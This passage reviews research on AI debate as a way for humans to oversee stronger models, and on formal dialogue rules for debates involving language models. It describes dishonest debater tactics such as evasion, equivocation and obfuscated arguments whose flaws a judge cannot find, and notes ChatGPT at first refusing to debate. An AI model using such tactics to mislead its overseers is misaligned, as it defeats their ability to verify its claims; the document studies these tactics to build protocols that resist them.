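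The prime-counting debate works for two reasons. The counts for the two halves add up to the total, so if the total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong. And "primes from 9 to 16" means the same thing in every round.

Neither has to hold for an ordinary claim. Ana's average follows from three figures: the bus time, the car time and the share of travellers who go by bus. If the average is wrong, at least one of those figures is wrong. But she claimed that the lane *cut* journey times, and all three figures could be right even if the whole fall happened because nearby roadworks ended. If the debate narrowed to the bus times and ended when the judge looked them up, she would win on a point that doesn't settle the dispute, and a judge who read only the last round would not notice.

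Irving and colleagues consider a judge who can follow only three statements at a time in a debate of a hundred. In theory the judge doesn't need to follow more, just as an amateur can referee a game of Go by checking each move against the rules and counting the score. They suspect that real people would judge worse under this restriction.

They also ran a small experiment to test the effect of fixing a claim in advance. Two programs saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing pixels to a judge, an image classifier that saw nothing else. The honest player argued for the right digit and the liar for a wrong one. When six pixels were revealed and the liar had to name its digit at the start, the honest player won on 88.9% of images, even though a win required beating all nine possible lies. When the liar could win with whichever wrong digit the judge ended up favouring, the honest player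 won on only 74.4%. With four pixels, the figures were 85.2% and 59.7%. The debates used no language, so the liar could gain only by leaving its claim open, not by reinterpreting it.

### Ambiguity and cross-examination

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on trials of AI debate with human debaters and judges. One debater defended the right answer to a tricky physics question and the other defended a wrong one. When the debaters wrote freely, the dishonest one could dodge questions, and judges had trouble keeping track of which objections had been answered. The researchers added a rule for each tactic they found.

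| Dishonest tactic | New rule |
|---|---|
| Evading questions and steering away from weak points | Each side lists its claims, the other side objects, and one claim with its objection becomes the topic of the next round |
| Making true statements that together mislead | The debaters can also debate which answer the statements in that round support |
| Using a word in whichever sense is convenient | The opponent can cross-examine an earlier copy of the debater |
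| Raising the same question again and again | A debater pays part of its score to choose the next topic |

In the third tactic, the debater changes the claim without changing its wording. Suppose a debater argues that the bus lane made traffic flow faster, because average journey times fell. The average fell per traveller but rose per vehicle, and the argument depends on the average per vehicle. The debater says it meant travellers if the opponent disputes the figures, and vehicles if the opponent disputes the inference. Barnes and Christiano compare this tactic to the motte and bailey.

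Cross-examination is meant to stop a debater from changing what a statement means once it is challenged. The organizers save a copy of each debater whenever it makes a statement. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant, and the copy has no information about which part of the argument is under attack. If the copy answers "per traveller", the opponent attacks the inference, and if it answers "per vehicle", the opponent attacks the figures. If the copy's answer contradicts what the debater says now, the opponent shows both answers to the judge.

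A commitment store preserves a speaker's words, but a saved copy of the speaker can also explain them and answer questions that nobody thought of at the time. That would help with the hard case of Ana's late clarification, because a copy of her from turn 1 could be asked whether she meant the average per traveller or per vehicle. The method works less well if she had neither meaning in mind, because two copies might give different answers and make an honest but vague speaker look like a liar.

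### Who has to find the flaw

The new rules did not solve another problem, which Barnes and Christiano call obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can build a long argument containing an error that neither side can find.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. The honest debater says it has prime factors smaller than itself, and supports this with a standard test that detects such numbers without finding the factors. The dishonest debater says it has none, because (1) it has no prime factor below some number *X* and (2) it has none above *X*. The honest debater knows that (1) or (2) is false, but can't say which without knowing something about the factors, and no efficient way of finding them is publicly known. If the dishonest debater splits the range again, the honest debater has the same difficulty.

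This is a question about the burden of proof. If the critic has to locate the flaw, the dishonest argument stands, because nobody can locate it. If the argument's author has to show that there is no flaw, a dishonest critic can defeat a sound argument by insisting that one of its many steps must be wrong, without saying which, as Ben could have done with his endless requests for evidence. The burden of criticism that van Laar and Krabbe discuss, which would make a critic clarify or argue for a doubt, doesn't help either, because when the argument is dishonest, the critic's vague doubt is correct and is the best anyone can do.

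Barnes and Christiano say that a judge sees nearly the same thing whether a long argument is honest or dishonest. In both cases, one side says that the argument probably has no flaw, and the other says that it probably does. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument will be right, but so will almost every step in the dishonest one. The problem gets worse as the argument gets longer. If each of an argument's 100 steps has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 37%.

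They conceded that the RSA example is too easy. An honest debater might persuade the judge that testing for primes is simpler than finding factors, so failing to point out a flaw counts for more in one argument than in the other. The physics questions worried them more. As far as they could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had studied, and the honest arguments weren't short either. In two honest arguments they partly mapped out, judges often needed to be at least 99% confident about small sub-claims, which they thought was probably unreasonable. They concluded that we can trust an argument only if a random search of its steps would be likely to find a flaw if the argument were wrong, either because the argument is short or because it would take many flaws to make it fail.

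### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) leaves the burden of locating the flaw with the critic but makes sure the critic can meet it. The proposer writes out the entire argument in steps that a person could check one by one, given enough time. The critic names a step that it thinks is wrong. The judge checks only that step, and the result decides the debate.

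An honest debater on either side wins an argument of *T* steps with about *T* log *T* effort, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. This version uses cross-examination, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues note is easy with a language model, since one can run it again without the earlier messages. The trick with RSA-2048 no longer works, because the dishonest debater would have to write out a check of every possible factor.

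People disagree about many steps, so a second version of the protocol uses probabilities. In the example, the proposer reviews studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. It leaves out one study and estimates a 75% chance that a person would find a clear methodological flaw in it. The critic objects, so the organizers ask human raters, and the proposer wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%. The proposer therefore has to estimate accurately how contestable each step is, but doesn't have to show that the study is flawed.

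The proof for this version requires that small errors don't accumulate. If the probability of each human judgement changes by at most δ, the probability of a "yes" at the end must change by less than *K* times δ. An honest side then wins at least three debates in five, and repeating the debate improves its chances. The number of human judgements grows with *K*² instead of the length of the argument. The published protocol still needs about 20 million judgements of the disputed step when *K* is 1, though proofs like this often use larger constants than necessary. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also had a computer check the main theorem for a slightly different version.

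The guarantees depend on a complete argument that a person could in principle check, and on debaters who can predict human judgements very accurately. The guarantees allow for variation in people's answers, but it is an open problem whether debate still works when people are consistently wrong about some questions.

### Putting a probability on each sub-claim

Writing everything out sacrifices the main attraction of debate, which is that the debaters discuss only a small part of a large argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, restore the narrowing and no longer ask the critic to find the flaw. The critic becomes an estimator, which presents no arguments and only states probabilities. The debate goes as follows:

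1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator states how likely each answer is.
2. The prover breaks the claim into sub-claims.
3. The estimator says how likely each sub-claim is to be true, including how the sub-claims depend on one another.
4. The prover picks a sub-claim and says whether the estimator's figure for it is too high, too low or about right. That sub-claim is the topic of the next round.
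5. After the last round, human judgement settles the final sub-claim.

The prover starts with a small reward that depends on the probability the estimator gave to the prover's answer. After that, it has to identify errors in the estimator's probabilities. In each round, the rules compare the estimator's probability for the current claim with the probability implied by its estimates for the sub-claims. The prover gains the difference if it correctly named the direction of the error and loses it otherwise. The last round makes the same comparison against the human verdict. The stakes increase each round.

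Suppose an argument has ten sub-claims, all of which must be true for the conclusion to hold. Both sides know that exactly one is false, but neither knows which. The estimator gives the conclusion a probability of 0 and each sub-claim a probability of 0.9, which is consistent. The prover picks a sub-claim at random and says that 0.9 is too low, and a human checks the sub-claim. The prover gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so its average gain is zero. The average is also zero if it says "too high". The obfuscated argument therefore fails without the estimator having to find the flaw.

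Now suppose that all ten sub-claims are true, the prover knows it, and the estimator states the same figures. If the prover says "too low" about any sub-claim, it is sure to gain 0.1. The estimator loses only 0.1 points, even though it was completely wrong about the conclusion. With a hundred sub-claims, it would lose only 0.01.

For this reason, the theorem requires a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being reversed whenever each sub-claim has at most a probability ε. For the chain of ten, ρ is 10. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this chain with the claim that most published studies find a drug effective, in a case where two-thirds of them do. To overturn that claim, the estimator would have to give the sub-claim about each favourable study roughly a one-in-four chance of being reversed, so ρ is 4 no matter how many studies there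 are.

They prove two results for a debate of *d* rounds. An honest prover that has a stable argument and can answer every sub-claim earns at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average against any estimator. For every prover, some estimator limits the prover's average earnings to that amount multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly, plus a small margin. Training a prover to maximize its reward should therefore lead it to answer correctly.

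The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so an individual verdict can still be wrong. The estimator's work also grows steeply with the number of sub-claims per round. For the ten in the example, it grows by a factor of 2³⁰ (about a billion). The proof constructs the estimator by a method that would need the right answers in advance, so it shows that a suitable estimator exists but not that training will find one. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in the main theorem. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed it.

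The prover loses by default in this protocol. An argument must be sound and also survive a little doubt about each of its parts, so a prover who knows the truth but has only a delicate argument for it will lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as erring on the side of safety. They suggest having a computer separately check mathematical proofs that are delicate in this way, as many are.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, to play this game on questions about long passages. The prover's reward stayed around or below zero, and the estimator's accuracy did not clearly improve. In a sample transcript from the 3-billion-parameter model, the estimator's probabilities stayed near 0.5, the first sub-claim didn't represent the original claim, and the next one had no direct connection to the first. Guan and Hou suspect a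 mismatch between the game's incentives and what this kind of training can teach. The models were far weaker than current ones and the debates were shallow, so the result is little evidence of what a strong model could learn. But it does show the assumption about sub-claims failing in practice, and the training did not directly reward the prover for keeping its sub-claims relevant.

Other theorists are trying to do without the second debater. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols in which a single prover has to convince the judge.

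### When telling the truth wins

These protocols are designed to reward honesty. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied when a simpler game does so. In their model, a world is a list of features, and a question is about some quantity that depends on them. Two debaters who know the whole list each state an answer, then take turns revealing features, *N* each. They don't lie about the features, because the judge could check them. The judge updates its belief after each reveal by the rules of probability, and the debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins.

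If the answer depends on no more than *N* features, truth wins, because either debater can reveal them all alone. If it depends on even one more, the result can be as wrong as possible. Kovařík and Carey describe three kinds of question that cause trouble:

- **Unfair questions.** To show that every item on a list is true, the honest debater must reveal every item, while the opponent only has to talk about something else.
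- **Unstable questions.** Each new feature can reverse the answer, so the judge may side with whoever spoke last.
- **Questions with distractions.** The dishonest debater reveals an apparent problem, and the honest one has to use a turn, or several, to explain it away. Enough of these exhaust the judge's patience.

The third kind resembles Ben's changes of subject, except that these distractions do bear on the answer until somebody explains them, so even a strict relevance rule would allow them.

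Reversing the order of the speakers can reveal problems with a debate. When the pieces of evidence are independent, who goes first doesn't matter, because each piece changes the odds by the same factor whenever it comes. If reversing the order changes the result a lot, the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth. This check doesn't require knowing the right answer, so researchers could run it on language models.

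Kovařík and Carey model debaters who only reveal facts and never make broader claims, and they regard this as an important limitation. They imagine a dispute over a photograph in which one debater says a brown patch is a dog's ear and the other says it is a white cat's collar. Each statement restricts what its speaker can say next. A debater loses by contradicting its answer or its earlier commitments, or by making a false claim so specific that the judge can check it. Kovařík and Carey call commitments "critical for the success of debate" and say that a realistic model would need what Prakken calls effect rules, which specify how each move changes the debaters' commitments. The later theorems about doubly-efficient and prover-estimator debate don't include such rules.

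### What the judge still has to read

In both of those protocols, the disputed claim is a string of symbols, and a fixed procedure computes its answer from the answers to its parts. The procedure guarantees that the parts are relevant, but in a debate in ordinary language, somebody has to decide whether the sub-claims together would settle the claim. Barnes and Christiano's rules let the debaters argue about that too, but the judge then has to understand the claim and all its parts at once, which the narrowing was supposed to avoid.

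The theorems also treat human judgement as a function from text to an answer, or to a probability of each answer. In the mathematical version, the rules determine which earlier steps the judge needs to see along with the disputed one. In ordinary language, someone has to decide which steps those are. If step 40 uses the phrase "average journey times" and step 1 defined this as the average per traveller, even a careful judge who sees only step 40 may assume it means the average per vehicle and so answer a different question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced doubly-efficient debate with the example of a long contract, of which a person would read only a few sentences. They mention that misplaced commas in laws and contracts have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. A critic might find such a comma, but the judge would still have to know what the clause was supposed to say.

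## Debates between people and models under formal rules

With a record of the debate, a judge could look up what an unclear earlier step was supposed to say. A language model can keep this record by extracting claims from free text and applying a formal dialogue model to them. *Formal Dialogue and Large Language Models* (Snaith and Wells, 2024) described preliminary work on using a dialogue game to regulate what a model says in a long conversation. Researchers have since run whole debates between people and models under such rules.

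### How PERSUASIO keeps the record

PERSUASIO is a debating platform that Jordan Robinson and three colleagues built for *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*. It applies a version of Prakken's rules to debates in ordinary English. The organizers give one debater a left-wing position and the other a right-wing one. The first speaker opens with a one-sentence claim, and the second has to take a position against it. Both sides therefore have a burden of proof from the start, and nobody can merely express doubt, the way Ben did at turn 2. After that, each side writes up to five sentences per turn.

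After every turn, a language model labels each sentence as one of six moves. Five are the usual "claim", "why", "since", "concede" and "retract". The sixth is "question", where a speaker asks for the other's view without demanding reasons. The model's input also includes the two previous turns, because the same words can be a different move depending on what came before. Ana's "buses now take 14 minutes, down from 18" is a "since" because Ben had just challenged her, but without the challenge it would be a "claim".

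The model then updates the commitment stores under Prakken's rules, but leaves out a claim or reason if it judges that the speaker's store already contains it or something "semantically similar". It also checks every concession and retraction against the opening claims, because a debater who concedes the opponent's opening claim or withdraws their own loses immediately.

The similarity check prevents duplicates, but it could also hide a claim shift. "The buses are quicker" is similar to "average journey times fell", and a clerk who treated them as the same claim would not record Ana's retreat at turn 7.

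Robinson and colleagues tested the labelling but not the updates to the stores. They had three models label 60 sentences, at most ten of each type, 20 times each. All three scored between 0.60 and 0.62 on macro-F1, a measure that penalises both missed and false labels and equals 1 when every label is correct. The models often confused "why" with "question", which does little harm because neither move adds anything to a store. But even on the other four types, which change the record and end debates, the best model, GPT-4o, scored only about 0.75. The test is also too small to show how often the platform misses a concession.

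### Who won, and who sounded better

Thirteen computer science students and nine model set-ups held 192 debates about government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare. Models debated each other 144 times, students debated models 36 times, and students debated each other 12 times. Nobody told the students whether their opponent was a person or a model.

The nine set-ups came from three models: GPT-4o (the version of August 2024), Grok 3 and Mistral Medium (the version of May 2025). Even the newest was about a year and a half old by December 2026. Each model debated in three ways. In the plain version, it wrote its replies directly. In the multi-agent version, it used separate prompts to draft three candidates for each reply the rules allowed, and another prompt to choose the most persuasive combination. The last version added examples retrieved from a database of political arguments.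 In every version, the model received both opening claims, both commitment stores and the full transcript before each reply, so the debates don't test how well models keep track without a record.

Robinson and colleagues ranked the 22 debaters twice, once by who won under the rules and once by how persuasive readers found them. For the second ranking, 3,234 crowdworkers made 9,702 comparisons. In each comparison they read two excerpts, each four turns long and from different debates, and chose the excerpt in which Speaker A argued more persuasively. Both rankings use a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each debater *i* a strength θ*ᵢ* so that the chance of *i* beating *j* is

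*e*^θ*ᵢ* / (*e*^θ*ᵢ* + *e*^θ*ⱼ*).

The table shows each set-up's place with the readers, followed by its place under the formal rules.

| Model | Plain | Multi-agent | Multi-agent with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3rd → 4th | 5th → 11th | 1st → 13th |
| Grok 3 | 9th → 12th | 4th → 3rd | 2nd → 14th |
| Mistral Medium | 8th → 2nd | 7th → 8th | 6th → 5th |

Readers put models in the first nine places. Under the formal rules, students took five of the top ten places, including first. (The article's text gives the number as six, but its ranking lists five.) The student whom readers placed last came tenth under the rules, and the student whom readers liked best fell to 20th.

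Robinson and colleagues conclude that there is a systematic gap between rhetorical fluency and argumentative strength, but their ranking supports a weaker conclusion. Students made up 13 of the 22 debaters, so an even mixture would have put about six of them in the top ten. Students filled all of the bottom eight places. On average, the models came 8th under the formal rules and the students 14th, compared with 5th and 16th among readers, so the models still led by six places, down from eleven.

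The students' places are also less certain than the models'. Going by the totals, each student took part in fewer than five debates on average, while each set-up took part in 36. With so few debates, luck alone can put a student at the top or the bottom. Robinson and colleagues call the study exploratory and report no significance tests. The two rankings order 38% of all pairs of debaters differently, compared with about half for two unrelated rankings.

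The readers' verdicts also have limits. Someone who reads four turns from the middle of a debate often can't tell whether a speaker is still defending the opening claim. The readers seldom agreed about a particular pair of excerpts, although left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning readers produced similar overall rankings. Their votes measure how a passage sounds, which favored the multi-agent versions because their selection prompts specified tone, clarity, emotional impact and a call to action.

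A comparison with better human debaters partly supports the gap. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024, debate 20 experienced debaters in 100 formal debates of six turns, each rated by five people. The model won 51.2% of the debates and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters. As in PERSUASIO, its advantage was in presentation. It generally scored higher than the people on clarity, confidence and formality, but it only matched them on most measures of substance, such as evidence and originality. These scores are raters' impressions, and nobody checked them against formal rules.

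### Winning by refusing to concede

A bigger problem for the formal ranking than small numbers is that a debater wins in PERSUASIO only if the opponent gives up, by conceding or by retracting their opening claim. If neither debater does, the debate ends in a draw after 40 turns, or after 30 minutes if a person is taking part. There is no default verdict against a speaker who has failed to prove their claim. Under Prakken's own rules, by contrast, who is ahead after every move depends on whether the opening claim is "in" or "out".

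Each model also decides for itself whether it has conceded, whereas GPT-4o decides for the students. Robinson and colleagues had the models judge themselves because they assumed that people in a debate recognise when their own position has been undermined. They acknowledge that some models may be too deferential and others too stubborn, and that a neutral adjudicator might give different results.

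A debater who never concedes could be rated much higher than one who argues equally well but concedes whenever refuted. Suppose one of them refutes the other in every debate, and each does so half the time. The debater who never concedes then wins half the debates and draws the rest. A draw counts as half a win for each side, so that debater scores 75% and the other 25%. The Bradley–Terry model would rate the debater who never concedes three times as strong.

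The instructions may also make the models less likely to concede. They tell each model that it wins if its opponent concedes or retracts, and they rank those two moves as the least persuasive. Robinson and colleagues don't report how many debates ended in draws, so readers can't estimate how much of the ranking comes from a refusal to concede.

Other experiments suggest that models differ greatly in how readily they change their answers. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), researchers asked models to reconsider their answers to multiple-choice questions without showing them any opposing argument. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its answer 12% of the time and Qwen3-Plus 74%. A model like Qwen3-Plus might lose many debates under PERSUASIO's rules even if its arguments were good. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) also reports large differences in how often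 models revised their first verdicts on moral dilemmas, although Claude and Gemini each revised about a third.

Conceding also has a large effect on persuasion. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), models tried to persuade people who disagreed with them. They succeeded in 71% of conversations where they held their position and 8% of those where they conceded. But a concession isn't always a defeat. About a fifth of the models' concessions came in their first message. In 14 of 119 cases, the model corrected a person who already agreed with the position it had to defend. PERSUASIO would record a loss for a debater that did this, even though it was being honest at the expense of its assigned side.

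A model may also say that it agrees with an objection without changing its answer. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) reports that models that said they strongly agreed with an objection always switched answers when both models came from the same family, but did so only 55% of the time when they came from different families. A clerk who recorded every such statement as a concession would therefore often be wrong when the models came from different families.

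PERSUASIO's rules also reward the wrong behaviour when a claim shifts. Ana would lose at once if she openly withdrew her claim about average times and defended only the faster buses, but she would get a draw if she never mentioned average times again and talked about cyclists until the time ran out. Experiments on AI debate usually avoid this problem by having a judge decide the winner. Carro and colleagues' prompt forbids debaters to concede, so refusing to concede can't distinguish one debater from another. PERSUASIO could instead use its record to work out whether each opening claim is in or out, but it would then need more accurate labels.

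### A debater that may redefine the topic

PERSUASIO at least records the opening claim. In the other large study of this kind, *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (de Wynter and Yuan, 2025), the language model could reconsider the disputed proposition at every turn. The debates used the DE model, which Yuan and two colleagues adapted from Mackenzie's system in 2008 for use in education. Players can assert, challenge or withdraw a proposition *P*. They can also ask whether *P* is the case, to which the only answers are "*P*", "not *P*" and "no commitment", or demand a resolution, which makes the other player settle an apparent contradiction.

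De Wynter and Yuan put a version of these rules into a prompt for GPT-4 Turbo. Before each reply, the model wrote down the opponent's apparent position and strategy, followed by its own. It received these notes again on later turns. In early trials it challenged people too much, sometimes questioning every statement, which is close to what Prakken calls filibustering. The original rules also lacked detail on concession. The researchers therefore limited the number of questions and told the model to say "I concede" when it ran out of arguments or could not refute the user.

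The prompt tells the model to work out the disputed proposition *P* on every turn and warns that it "may change and expand across turns". It also permits a "switch" strategy, which changes the focus of the argument. The rules therefore help the model respond to its opponent but do not keep either side to the original claim. De Wynter and Yuan report that "topic escalation" was common and that listeners accepted it. One debate began with whether it is wise for a couple to have children and moved on to overpopulation and extinction. A listener declared both sides correct based on arguments made late in the debate.

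The study includes 51 debates with 984 utterances in total. In 28 debates, a person debated GPT-4 Turbo with the DE rules. In another 10, a person debated ordinary ChatGPT, and in the other 13, two models debated each other, both using the DE rules. People chose their own topics, from whether cats are better than dogs to whether cannabis should be legal in the UK.

People preferred debating the model that had the rules to debating ChatGPT without them. They rated its persuasive skill 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.1 for ChatGPT, and were also more satisfied. Eleven per cent said it had changed their position, compared with 3% for ChatGPT, although 3% is hard to reconcile with only ten debates. People conceded in ten of the 28 debates with the rules and in one of the ten without.

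These differences are weak evidence that the rules made the model argue better. ChatGPT had a different system prompt. It first refused to debate, so the researchers told it that it was a bot helping the user to practise, which may have made it a gentler opponent. The article also gives conflicting win rates. In one place, the annotators named the person as winner in 44% of debates with the rules and 30% with ChatGPT. In another, the figures are 29% and 50%, which reverses the comparison.

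Listeners' verdicts can depend on who they think is speaking. In one experiment, researchers converted the debates to audio, with similar male voices for both sides, and played them to three groups of five people. Listeners who didn't know that AI was involved reported changing their position 62% of the time, compared with about 34% for those who knew that at least one speaker was an AI and about 35% for those who knew which speakers were AIs. All three groups heard the same arguments, so the quality of the arguments can't explain the difference.

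### What models noticed when they read the debates

De Wynter and Yuan also asked whether models can follow a debate as readers. Five professional annotators extracted the arguments from each turn and answered a list of questions about them. GPT-4o, o3-mini, Phi-3.5 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 then did the same task. The researchers used models that hadn't taken part in the debates so that none would favour its own text.

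The table shows the best agreement that any model reached with the human annotators, measured by weighted Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o scored best on every question, sometimes with an automatically tuned prompt.

| Question | Best model's agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Does the speaker give reasons for the thesis? | 0.30 |
| Are the reasons consistent? | 0.61 |
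| Are the reasons relevant to the thesis? | 0.61 |
| Do the reasons strengthen the thesis? | 0.37 |
| How convincing is the argument? | 0.49 |
| Has the speaker addressed the counterarguments? | 0.34 |
| How many points does the argument deserve? | 0.48 |
| Who won the debate? | 0.49 |

The annotators agreed with each other much more closely, averaging 0.86 across the first seven questions, but their agreement on the winner was only 0.41.

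The questions about relevance and counterarguments come closest to testing whether a model can keep track of a debate, but neither tests it directly. Relevance is judged against the speaker's "thesis", which is whatever conclusion the speaker is arguing for at that moment. If Ana had supported her remark about cyclists with good accident figures, she would have earned top marks for relevance even though she had changed the subject. A model could therefore agree perfectly with the annotators about relevance and still miss every claim shift. On the counterarguments question, an argument gets the highest mark if the speaker has answered every counterargument or if there were none to answer, so an opening statement gets the same mark as a thorough reply. The agreement of 0.34 is poor evidence that models can tell when a speaker has met a tactical burden, but it doesn't clearly show that they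 can't.

People called 24% of the debates draws, while GPT-4o did so in 2%, o3-mini in 4%, and the other models never did. Judges who almost always name a winner are unlikely to notice when neither side has made its case. But the models weren't told who had the burden of proof, so the result doesn't show how they would have used a default verdict.

The model judges also favoured the second player, choosing that side in 62% of debates on average, while human judges chose the first player in 39% and the second in 37%. The second player was usually a model and the first usually a person, so the study can't show whether the model judges favoured whoever spoke second, the polished prose that models write, or arguments that really were better.

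### Does poor agreement show a lack of understanding?

De Wynter and Yuan conclude that models are persuasive but "do not understand the dialogue", and even suggest that successful argument doesn't require understanding. Their data can't support conclusions this strong.

GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo argued well, while GPT-4o and three other models annotated the debates badly. Using different models for the two tasks was a sensible precaution against favouritism, but it means the study does not show that any single model can argue persuasively and still fail to understand its own debate.

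Low agreement is harder to defend as evidence of poor understanding when the question is who won, because people can follow a debate and still disagree about the winner. The annotators agreed with each other less than GPT-4o agreed with them, so by that standard they didn't understand the debates either. The comparison favours GPT-4o somewhat, because the researchers compared it with the annotators' majority verdict, which is steadier than any one person's.

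On the other questions, the annotators' agreement partly reflects shared conventions. They did a practice round, and the researchers revised the instructions in response to their comments. The models received the revised instructions and some examples, and the automatic procedure tuned GPT-4o's prompt on a single debate. The scores also suggest that the models may have divided the text into arguments differently from the annotators. GPT-4o judged fairly well whether reasons were relevant, yet no model did well at judging whether the speaker gave any. That would be odd if the models mainly had trouble understanding the text. A model that extracts a conclusion without the sentence supporting it will report that the speaker gave no reasons. The models often chose that answer, and some often replied that a passage contained no argument.

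De Wynter and Yuan's other evidence is that the models' choice of winner often didn't match the points they had given each player's arguments. People chose the player with more points 73% of the time, compared with an average of 55% for the models and about 35% for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The lowest figures are hard to excuse, but a mismatch isn't always a mistake, because the player with more points doesn't always deserve to win. In Prakken's example about Paul's car, a single unanswered objection decided the outcome, however many points Paul's other arguments might have earned.

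The same researchers had reached a similar conclusion from very different results. In 2024, de Wynter and Yuan, in *I'd Like to Have an Argument, Please*, found that GPT-4 did well at matching the points in scientific reviews with the replies to them, scoring 54 compared with 40 for the best specialised system. They still concluded that it wasn't reasoning, because its scores changed a lot when they asked for the same answers in a different format. With one format, its score fell to 10, below random guessing. Changing the format is a better kind of test than comparing a model's labels with people's, because a reader who understands who answered whom should be able to say so in more than one way. But if the format matters so much, a low score in one format may be a poor guide to what a model can do, which can also count against the later study.

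De Wynter and Yuan are more careful in the version of the study they published in July 2026. They write in the abstract that models "are unable to show comprehension" of deeper structures such as argument quality and supporting premises, and they only question whether a convincing debater must show that it knows what it is talking about. That wording fits the evidence better, at least for the models in the 2025 version. The debaters dated from June 2023 and April 2024, and the newest annotator came out in January 2025, nearly two years before the strongest models of December 2026.

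## Can models recover who is answering what?

The models in de Wynter and Yuan's annotation test seemed to divide the debates into arguments differently from people. Dividing up the text is the first step of argument mining, and every later step depends on it. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order. A program splits a text into units and sets aside those that aren't part of an argument. It labels each remaining unit, for example as a claim or a premise. Then it decides which units are connected, and finally whether each connection is support or attack.

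One wrong link between units can obscure the original claim. Ana's turn 5, which gives the average for all travellers, supports turn 1, but it comes straight after Ben's objection in turn 4 that most people drive. Suppose a program links turn 5 to turn 4, as an attack on that objection, and gets every other link right. Its graph then shows only the bus times as direct support for turn 1. When Ana says at turn 7 that the buses are quicker, she seems to be repeating her whole case. Anyone who reads only the graph will think the dispute was always about buses.

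A program that labels each turn's stance, meaning whether it is for or against the bus lane, would not detect the mistake. Ana's opening claim and her turn 9 remark about cyclists both favour the lane, so the labels would correctly show that she never changed sides, but not that she had stopped defending her claim.

### Finding a link is harder than labelling it

Models are good at telling whether one argument supports or attacks another when the two are already known to be related. In *Assisted Debate Builder with Large Language Models* (2024), Faugier, Armetta and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, on pairs of arguments from Kialo, a website where users arrange debates as trees. Although the training pairs came only from debates about law, politics and sport, the model achieved an F1 score of about 91% across ten subject areas. The same model without this training scored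 about 75% when given four examples in its prompt. But every pair in the test was related, so the test didn't measure whether the model can recognize unrelated arguments, such as turns 9 and 10.

*Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) includes that third answer. Three people with expertise in EU politics labelled 481 pairs of arguments from the European Parliament as attack, support or neither, with overall agreement of 76.6%. On this new material, large reasoning models without special training did better than smaller models trained for the task. High scores like Mistral's may therefore not carry over to a different kind of debate.

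ArgBench is the broadest recent test. Ajjour and colleagues converted 33 existing datasets into 46 tasks and ran eleven models on them, of which GPT-4.1 did best. With four examples per prompt, its average F1 score (1 is perfect) was 0.60 on the argument-mining tasks, 0.66 on a group that includes stance, and 0.56 on a group that includes fallacies. The mining average probably understates how well GPT-4.1 labels links, because the mining tasks also include splitting texts into units, where only an exact match counts. It scored 0.21 on one of those splitting tasks.

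Six of the sixteen mining tasks concern links, and in all six the model receives a ready-made pair, usually with some of the surrounding text. Inputs for all sixteen tasks were meant to be at most 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. The results therefore can't show whether a model would connect turn 40 of a debate to turn 3.

Bhargava, Tonelli and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Structure Prediction in Online Conversations*, gave models transcripts of real conversations and had them find the units, pair each with what it answered, and label the link. The table shows the results for one of the best set-ups, in which Qwen2.5-14B saw five examples and produced the whole graph at once.

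| Source of the conversations | Links spanning three or more sentences | Units found | Links found and correctly labelled | Predicted links that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC *Question Time* | 8% | 64% | 22% | 44% |
| Reddit, on the 2016 US presidential debates | 26% | 65% | 17% | 41% |
| A cooperative mystery game | 25% | 43% | 8% | 27% |

The models found it harder to pair units than to label the relation between them. When they paired two units correctly, they nearly always recognised support and usually recognised attack. But they proposed few links, and in the Reddit and mystery-game conversations they mostly connected adjacent units. In one Reddit exchange, a model had to connect "You are wrong" to "he's killing it", which takes more context than either remark contains.

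A link counts only if the model has found the units at both ends, so some links were missed because a unit was missed. If the model finds 64% of the units and its misses are independent, it will find both ends about 41% of the time. By that rough calculation, it recovered about half of the *Question Time* links it could have recovered, and a little over 40% of those in the mystery game. Much of the drop on the mystery game would then come from splitting the text badly. These models were small, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, and far weaker than the best of late 2026. But the conversations were also very short, averaging between 221 and 406 tokens, so the models were missing connections within a page of text.

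### Scoring the arguments in a debate

*Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) gave larger models a cleaner version of this test. It used debates for which people had already drawn the argument graph, and removed the arrows showing which arguments supported or attacked which. The models saw only a numbered list of the arguments in their original order, without speakers' names. They had to rank the arguments from strongest to weakest, taking the missing relations into account.

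The researchers computed the correct ranking from the hidden graph by a method called QuAD (Quantitative Argumentation Debate). Every argument starts with a weight of 0.5. If its attackers have final scores *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, and it has no supporters, its own score is

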